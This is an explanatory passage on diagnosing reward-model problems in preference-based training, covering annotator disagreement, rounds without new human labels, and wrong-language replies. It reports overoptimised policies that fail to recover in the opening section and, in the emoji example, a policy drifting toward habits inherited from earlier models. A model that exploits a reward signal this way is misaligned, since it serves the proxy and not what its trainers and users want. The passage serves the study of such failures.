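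### Separating the annotators from the schedule

When a model gets worse after several rounds, the team needs to know whether to change the annotators' instructions or the training schedule. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, policies failed to recover when training continued from an overoptimised one. The same reward model acted as the annotator throughout, so changes in human judgement cannot explain the failure. A team with the same problem would gain little from replacing its annotators.

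Rounds without new human information also achieve little. When Xu and colleagues repeated their process five times with no human labels, accuracy on the conversation data rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels it reached 87.7%, but only 75.8% when they neither duplicated those labels in the training data nor removed doubtful AI labels. The larger gain required both new human labels and a way to stop the older AI labels from outweighing them.

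Disagreement among annotators can hide improvement in a reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people label each pair, then trained a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair. This raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% on test pairs with a single label, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three people agreed. Training only on unanimous pairs gave almost the same result, 70.9%. For this task, collecting several labels per pair was more useful for testing the reward model than for training it.

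Some faults come from the preference data. Meta's reward model gave higher scores to English replies to Hindi messages, so the team collected extra comparisons to correct this. These comparisons, together with changes to the supervised and DPO data, reduced replies in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set.

Other faults can pass from round to round even if annotators don't favor them. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the responses before the reward model scored them, so adding emojis could not raise the policy's reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy imitating the style of the conversation histories used as prompts. Those histories contained earlier models' messages, so one version's habits could spread to the next even if annotators disliked them.

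A team could distinguish these causes by including some old pairs in every new batch. If annotators judge those pairs differently than before, their standards have changed. If their choices stay the same but the reward model fails on new pairs, the responses or prompts have probably changed, and the team needs fresh comparisons more than new instructions.
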